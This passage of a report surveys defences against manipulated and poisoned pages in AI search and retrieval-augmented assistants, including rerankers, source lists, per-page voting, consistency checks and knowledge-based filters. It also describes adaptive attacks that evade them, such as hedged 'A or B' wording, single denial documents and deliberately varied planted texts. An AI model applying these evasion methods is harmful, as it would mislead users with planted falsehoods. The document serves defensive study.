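A low rate may not be what users need, however. The rewritten page states the same facts as the original, which was a reasonable source for the answer. The system passes five of the ten candidates to the model, so a page picked at random would reach it half the time, and the original page's rate would probably have been well above 6%. The defence therefore cancels the advantage of the rewriting and also excludes an accurate page because of its style. The laboratory that tested the Kestrel might lose its place too if it improved its page in the honest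 ways described earlier. Nestaas and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty, noting that it is unclear how to defend fully against manipulation when there is no agreed boundary between it and honest optimisation.

All seven rewriting methods also predate the defence. The researchers have published their code, so an attacker could test drafts against the same kind of reranker and keep the ones it doesn't demote. The tests of *SCI-Defense* (2026), a detector for product rankings, include invented certifications and fake ratings, but the program that wrote them likewise had no access to the defence.

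### Counter-GEO-Bench

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tests whether a defence can block optimised pages that contain false claims while leaving accurate optimised pages alone. For each of 247 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of five source pages in two ways. One version improved the presentation and kept the facts. The other used the same kind of optimisation to insert a false claim, supported by invented studies or experts.

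Without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 55.7% across three open models. An answer that hedged or gave both the truth and the false claim counted as half a success. Two widely available safety filters made little difference: Granite Guardian reduced the rate to 54.0% and Llama Guard 3 to 52.5%. These filters look for content such as threats or instructions for crime, and flagged fewer than 1% of the chunks. With one of the three models, Granite Guardian made the answer worse for 74 questions and better for 57. Zheng and colleagues explain that removing an honest chunk can remove the evidence against the false claim.

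The researchers also trained their own detector, C-GEO Guard. It learns what false rewrites have in common, computes a typical vector for each of eight kinds of manipulation, and removes any chunk whose vector is too close to one of them. This reduced the manipulation's success rate to 29.2%. When the rewritten page was honest, the detector removed 2.2% of chunks, about the same as when no page had been rewritten.

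C-GEO Guard doesn't check facts, so it must be detecting how the falsehoods are written. The instructions for writing the false versions required the claim to appear at least three times. With separately written instructions that lacked this requirement, the detector reduced success only from 50.6% to 34.4%. A false claim stated once, in plain prose, may be even harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who write to evade the detector.

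GEO Defender's 6.2% is the rate at which answers use an accurate page, while C-GEO Guard's 29.2% is the rate at which they adopt a false claim, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which defence is better.

### Exclusion lists, account histories and copies

Other measures are based on a page's source rather than its text. The simplest is a list of sites that the system may not retrieve. In the GDI test described earlier, such a list reduced the number of answers for which Claude's search results included the blocked sites from 30 of 34 to one. The answers still agreed with the contested claims about as often as before, perhaps because the model found the same claims elsewhere.

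An exclusion list does little harm to honest newcomers because they aren't on it, but a propagandist can evade it by registering a new web address. Adding Reddit or Baijiahao to the list would also exclude everything that honest people write there. In the test on research agents described earlier, blocking such platforms hardly changed the reports' scores, but the scores were a poor measure of how much first-hand experience was lost.

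Favouring established sites leaves little chance for a disposable website, but also for a new laboratory with the only test of a water filter. Chen and colleagues found that AI search already favours such sites, with ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative sites nearly 50% higher than Google's. The researchers also warn that this makes a comment or a hacked page on a trusted site more valuable to an attacker.

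A platform or search engine could instead weigh each account's history. Among the main Bilibili accounts that Tang and colleagues traced in China, 96% published a paid placement within 90 days of their first article, and none had posted ordinary articles for a year before their first placement. Requiring a record of ordinary posts would have affected nearly all of them. But vendors can prepare for such a rule. The network already included 250 accounts with old registrations that began posting only in 2024 or later, and 69 that had resumed after at least a year without posting. Many accounts are also active for only a season or two, so a slow review may finish after the vendor has stopped using them.

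Giving no weight to accounts without a history also penalizes honest newcomers, such as someone who joins a forum to describe a faulty filter. A system could reduce this harm by giving new accounts some weight, but less than established ones, and by applying the measure to the largest distributors first. In the Chinese network, 116 accounts, or 5.8% of those studied, carried 27.5% of the placements.

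The remaining option is to count a coordinated group of pages as one source. In the Chinese bicycle campaign, 51 of the 98 references behind Baidu's answers had the client's name or story in their titles. Suppose all 51 came from the campaign and the other 47 were independent. Counting the campaign's pages as one source would reduce its share from 52% of the references to one of 48, or 2%.

Finding the group is the hard part. Google already merges pages with similar content, but only 7.5% of the network's placements had exactly the same title as one on another account, and 14% had a nearly identical one. Matching titles would therefore miss most placements, so the system would also need the signals that Tang and colleagues used, such as shared clients and posting times. Those signals can also flag honest people. Owners of a new bicycle may all review it in the week it goes on sale, and forum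 users who independently recommend the same repair may describe it in similar words. Merging their posts would treat many people's experience as one opinion, but this is a milder mistake than deleting the posts, because the group keeps one place in the results.

Merging also doesn't help in a data void. If every page about an invented wristband comes from one vendor, merging them leaves a single source with no competitors.

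### When authors write for the ranking

All these measures try to improve the ranking of pages that already exist. Most search systems follow the probability ranking principle, ordering pages by how likely they are to be relevant. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, accept that this is best for a fixed set of pages, under certain assumptions. But publishers change their pages in response to the ranking, so it also affects what content is available to search later.

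In one game-theoretic model, each publisher tries to rank first for as many searches as possible. A ranking method is judged by how well it serves the people searching at equilibrium, when no publisher can gain by changing its own page. Ordering by relevance gives the best result if every page covers one topic and all publishers write equally well. Ordering by relevance can fall short if some publishers write better on some topics than others, or if a page can cover several topics.

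In one of their illustrations, a publisher deletes the parts of a page that only it can offer, because the rest will then rank higher for popular searches. Suppose 60% of searches about the Kestrel filter are about its flow rate and 40% are about lead, and the laboratory is the only site with lead results. Its page covers both topics, with a relevance of 0.7 to each. A rival's page covers only flow rate, with a relevance of 0.8. If the laboratory deletes its section on lead, its relevance to flow rate rises to 0.9, above the rival's, but people asking about lead find nothing.

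A ranking rule can always put the most relevant page first, or it can pick at random among pages with a relevance of at least 0.7.

| | Laboratory keeps the lead section | Laboratory deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance order: searches where the laboratory is first | 40% | 60% |
| Relevance order: average relevance of the first result | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Random choice: searches where the laboratory is first | 70% | 30% |
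| Random choice: average relevance of the first result | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Relevance order serves readers better than random choice for either version of the laboratory's page. But under relevance order the laboratory gains by deleting the section on lead, so readers get 0.54, while under random choice it gains by keeping the section, so they get 0.73. Deleting the section also creates a data void, which anyone can fill with a page claiming that the Kestrel removes lead.

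Honest publishers can also compete for rankings, and Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, stress that the consequences go well beyond the need to fight spam. *The Search for Stability* (2023) adds that ranking by relevance can be unstable, which harms users in the long run even though it gives the best results at any one moment. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) therefore compares ranking methods by their stability and the variety of their results. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* treats ranking manipulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between publishers, and finds that the cost of an attack helps determine whether they keep refraining from it.

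These models are heavily simplified. Much of the 2017 analysis has only two publishers, and the 2026 study of diversification assumes that publishers know the ranking method. The Kestrel example also leaves out a risk of random choice by assuming that the system can measure relevance correctly. If a planted page reached the 0.7 threshold for flow rate, it would join the draw on equal terms and come first in a third of those searches, even if ranking by relevance would always have placed a better page above it.

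## Countermeasures at the generation stage

Ranking defences don't keep out every planted page. Other defences assume that some of the pages the retriever returns are planted, and try to get a good answer from the model anyway.

### One answer per page

An assistant normally puts all the retrieved pages into one input, so a planted page can affect how the model treats the others. CorruptRAG, the single-text attack described earlier, exploits this with text that describes the honest pages as outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG. It has the model answer from each page separately, so that a planted page can corrupt only the answer based on it, and then combines the answers.

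For a multiple-choice question, the system combines the answers by a vote. Suppose a buyer asks whether the Kestrel removes lead, and the system retrieves ten pages. Eight of them lead the model to the right answer, one leads it to the false answer, and one doesn't mention lead, so the model abstains. The right answer is ahead by seven votes. If an attacker replaces one of the eight good pages with a planted one, the right answer loses a vote and the false answer gains one, so the lead shrinks by two:

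lead after r replacements = (right votes − false votes) − 2r

If an attacker replaces three pages, the right answer still wins by five votes to four, but a fourth replacement makes it lose by four to five. The wording of the planted pages doesn't matter, because no page gets more than one vote. The system therefore guarantees its answer against any attacker who replaces at most three of these ten pages, even one who knows exactly how the defence works.

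Most questions have no fixed list of answers, and a simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for free text. One extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops those that appear in too few answers. The model then answers from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again. The other method builds a single answer token by token. At each step, it adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token when reading each page separately. One page can add at most 1 to a token's total. If the top two totals are too close, the system can use the token the model would have chosen without any pages.

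### What RobustRAG guarantees and what it costs

Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten Google results per question and assumed that the attacker controlled one of them. They certified an answer if it stayed right whatever the attacker wrote on that page and wherever the page ranked. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model. The results for short-answer questions use the keyword method. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current events.

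| Questions | Right with no attack | Certified right |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% | 38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 61% | 26% |

The certified figures are minimums, and RobustRAG did much better against a real attack. The attack planted a page that repeated a PoisonedRAG-style falsehood ten times. On the short-answer RealtimeQA questions, RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 15% and raised accuracy from 16% to 72%.

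The guarantee is weaker if the attacker can edit a page that already ranks, such as a wiki or a forum thread. Adding a new page pushes out only the lowest-ranked result, but an attacker who can edit existing pages can corrupt the most useful one. Under this kind of attack, certified accuracy on the short-answer RealtimeQA questions fell from 38% to 28%. The researchers calculated all these rates using clean pages and known correct answers, so the rates apply to a set of test questions, and a user can't use them to judge whether a particular answer is safe.

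Answering from each page separately works badly when no single page has the whole answer. If a buyer asks whether the Kestrel removes more lead than a rival filter, and each lab report covers only one filter, the model should answer "I don't know" for every page. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones.

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, measured the loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several pages. With no attack, RobustRAG answered 54% correctly with each of three models, compared with 71% to 82% for the undefended systems. GPT-4o got 64% right without retrieval. RobustRAG also lowered accuracy from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions, where one page is usually enough, so reducing the answers to keywords probably loses information too.

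Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG takes 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system, while Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times as long. The difference may come from how each team ran RobustRAG, since the model can process the pages in parallel.

### Looking for pages that agree

RobustRAG gives the tenth search result the same vote as the first. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that the ranking is useful evidence, because it is harder to get a planted page to the top of the results than to the bottom. Their method works as follows:

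1. The model answers from each page separately, and the system drops any page that yields "I don't know".
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction.
3. A program finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
4. The model reads all the pages in that set together and writes the final answer.

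If pages 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do pages 1, 2 and 5, but page 3 contradicts page 5, ReliabilityRAG keeps pages 1, 2 and 3. The model then works from whole pages, which helps with longer answers. When GPT-4o mini wrote short biographies with no attack, a judge model scored ReliabilityRAG 80 out of 100, RobustRAG 61 and the undefended system 81.

This method would keep exactly the honest pages if a majority of pages were honest, honest answers never conflicted and the checker never made a mistake. With an imperfect checker, the guarantee covers attacks on up to a fifth of the pages, and the chance of failure shrinks as the number of pages grows. The table shows accuracy on RealtimeQA with GPT-4o mini when one of ten pages contained a false claim.

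| Defence | No planted page | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Comparing every possible set of pages becomes too slow for long lists. For 50 pages, the system instead draws 20 random samples of two pages, has the model answer from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Each page is 90% as likely to be drawn as the page above it, so the first page gets about 10% of the draws and the last gets less than 0.1%.

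A planted page reached the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it was ranked first, but for only 0.8% when it was ranked last. The first-place result is far worse than the theory suggests. In one of the paper's examples, a planted page with 10% of the draws causes a failure at most about 2% of the time, provided the selection step is reliable. Shen and colleagues note that many pages are irrelevant. Once the system drops them, a planted page at the top has much more influence than its original 10%.

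### Checking pages against the model's own knowledge

A model can compare retrieved pages with what it learned in training, which a newly planted page can't change. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method in which the model writes a short passage from memory before reading the retrieved ones, or writes nothing if it has no reliable information. The model then sorts all the passages into groups whose contents agree and sets aside irrelevant text. It proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable one, considering where the information came from and how many passages support it.

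Wang and colleagues tested AstuteRAG on ordinary search errors rather than attacks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it answered 61.7% of questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for standard retrieval and 54.5% for the model alone. On about 19% of the questions, the model gave conflicting answers with and without retrieval, and one of them was right. The answer without retrieval was right in 47.4% of these cases and the answer with retrieval in 52.6%, so always trusting either one would be right only about half the time. AstuteRAG chose the right answer in about 80% of these cases.

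TrustRAG adds a filter before this comparison. When an attacker generates several texts for the same question, the texts tend to have similar vectors. The filter sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters and removes a cluster if its vectors are too similar. It also checks how many words the texts share, so that it doesn't discard legitimate texts grouped with a single planted one. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

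| Share of texts planted | No defence | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 29% | 2% |

TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly even when every retrieved text was planted. Those texts supported false answers, so the correct ones must have come from the model's memory. But the model got 70% of the questions right without retrieval or any defence, so the result is weak evidence of how well TrustRAG handles questions the model can't answer from memory.

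*After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) notes that a model without up-to-date knowledge has to rely entirely on external text. News is the obvious example. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B without retrieval answered only 8% of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions correctly, and Llama 2 answered 2%.

AstuteRAG was less accurate than the undefended system on RealtimeQA when Shen and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini. It scored 60% compared with 77% when there was no attack, and 39% compared with 45% when a false page ranked first. It also lost about eight percentage points on Natural Questions without an attack, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the poor results.

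Outdated training data can also lead a system to reject an accurate page. If the Kestrel's manufacturer introduces a new cartridge and a laboratory confirms that it removes lead, a model trained on reviews of the old cartridge may reject the laboratory's finding because it conflicts with those reviews.

### Attacks adapted to the defences

Defences often do well against earlier attacks but worse against attackers who know how they work. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence that cut the success of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% in a collection of 2.68 million texts. But attacks adapted to the defence exposed what the paper calls fundamental limitations. The layers can fail together because they rely on the same retrieved evidence, so adding more layers of this kind may not help much.

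*DenialRAG* (2026) tests an attack that plants a single document denying information the model already has. The attack succeeded on 75% to 86% of questions in three collections against AstuteRAG with Mistral-7B, and on 42% of HotpotQA questions against RobustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B. These are among the defences' worst results in the study, and both considerably reduced attack success in many other tests. AstuteRAG also depends on the model's ability to weigh conflicting evidence, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may work less well with weaker models.

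Shen and colleagues attacked their own defence by exploiting its contradiction checker. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the checker rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting A. When the planted page was in first place, this wording raised the share of questions where it reached the final selection from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when the honest pages supported only A.

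The test is less reassuring for recommendations, because an advertiser may be satisfied if the answer mentions its product along with others. Suppose a genuine page recommends three Austin restaurants, and a planted page recommends the same three plus Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant from the Reddit experiment. The pages don't contradict each other, so the system may keep both and add Sol Azteca to the answer.

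An attacker could try to evade TrustRAG's filter by making the planted texts less alike. Zhou and colleagues tested this by varying the texts' style and reasoning, and the attack still succeeded at most 9% of the time on Natural Questions. However, they tested the whole system, so the model's memory may have helped block texts that the filter missed. The filter can't do much about a single planted text because there are no similar texts for it to cluster with. With Llama 3.1 8B and one planted text per question, the attack succeeded half the time when the filter was the only defence.

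### When the honest pages are outnumbered or missing

A majority vote gives the wrong answer if one campaign supplies most of the pages that address the question. This can happen on the real web, where more than half of the references behind Baidu's answers about the Chinese bicycle brand had the brand or its story in their titles. In the PoisonedRAG test, the attack's success rate against RobustRAG rose from 27% to 63% once planted texts were in the majority. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) adds that stricter filtering may discard relevant text when few documents are planted.

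An attacker may need to replace far fewer than half of the retrieved pages, because many pages don't answer the question. When Shen and colleagues searched Google for three sets of questions, only 19% to 31% of the results contained the right answer, partly because the study used the short extracts shown with search results. If three of ten pages give the right answer and the other seven give none, an attacker can win the vote two to one by replacing two of the three with pages that give the same wrong answer. The guarantee in the earlier example held against three replacements only because eight pages had the right answer.

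In a data void, the planted page may be the only one that answers the question. When a BBC reporter invented a hot dog contest for technology journalists, no honest page contradicted him. If nine unrelated pages had come back with his, all four defences would have had trouble:

- **RobustRAG** keeps a keyword if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer. With only one answer, it keeps every keyword.
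- **ReliabilityRAG** drops the nine unrelated pages and keeps the reporter's page as the largest consistent set.
- **AstuteRAG and TrustRAG** ask the model what it knows about the contest, and it knows nothing.

### Declining to answer

An assistant could refuse to answer unless at least two independent sources agree. That rule would have kept assistants from repeating the hot dog story, but it would also suppress an honest laboratory's report if no one else had tested the Kestrel for lead. If an assistant refused whenever its sources conflicted, a manufacturer could hide a bad test result just by publishing a page that contradicts it.

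Refusing every question would reduce the attack success rate to zero, so that rate alone is a poor measure of a defence. *PRA-RAG* (2026) therefore minimises successful attacks while keeping accuracy at or above a set minimum. Its defence also calculates a limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence.

Models differ in how readily they abstain. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia et al., 2026) compared two open models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, across 432 system configurations. On average, gpt-oss-120b abstained 8 percentage points less often than Llama 4 Scout and gave the attacker's answer 17 points more often. Although it answered more questions, it gave the right answer 9 points less often. Retrieving five passages instead of two reduced abstention by about 5 points, so a system that retrieves more text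 may answer more often even if some of that text is planted.

### Warnings and citations

A system can warn readers that the evidence is weak and still give them the answer. In the tests of GEO Defender, warning the model itself with a fixed instruction about manipulated sources barely reduced its use of rewritten pages. Warning readers is useful only if the system can detect when a warning is needed. Shen and colleagues suggest detecting when the retrieved pages form several internally consistent groups that disagree with one another, then presenting each view or asking the user to clarify the question.

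A system that warns users when sources disagree will give no warning in a data void, where no page contradicts the claim. It could instead report how many independent sources it found. "Only one website makes this claim" would have been a fair warning about the hot dog contest. Counting sources would not have worked for the bicycle brand unless the system had recognised that many of the pages belonged to one campaign. In the shopping test described earlier, chatbots seldom warned users when they showed a risky site.

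Citations let a reader check whether a page supports an answer, but they don't establish that the page is right. If a planted page falsely says the Kestrel removes lead and the assistant repeats the claim with a link, an automatic citation checker would approve the answer because it matches the source. The answer may look even better supported if the assistant cites five copies of the claim.

Telling a model to stick to its sources can also weaken its defence against false pages. Xiang and colleagues instruct the model to use the supplied context "and not prior knowledge". This keeps the model from filling gaps with guesses, but it also makes the model less likely to reject a page that contradicts what it learned in training. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG instead use the model's prior knowledge to check retrieved pages, at the risk of rejecting true pages that report something new.

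Citations help most when readers open them and can judge the source. A link is less useful if the page is made to look like an independent review, and an assistant may not cite every page that influenced its answer.

### Do newer models resist better?

More capable models seem to resist some planted claims better, but the evidence is mixed. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with one planted text and no defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 24% to 48% of questions with GPT-4o and 70% to 81% with Llama 3.1 8B. But GPT-4o could already answer more of the questions correctly, so its lower rate doesn't show that it would resist planted claims better on an unfamiliar subject. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and most tests of these defences used models of that age or smaller ones.

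Results for newer models vary with the task. CRCP, the attack designed to survive chunking and reranking, worked about as well on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, as on GPT-4o. In the product-ranking experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually put the most heavily optimised page last and ChatGPT running GPT-6 usually put it first, but the two were tested under different conditions. In the audit of Russian claims in data voids, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims about as often as Mistral Large but was less likely to present them as true.
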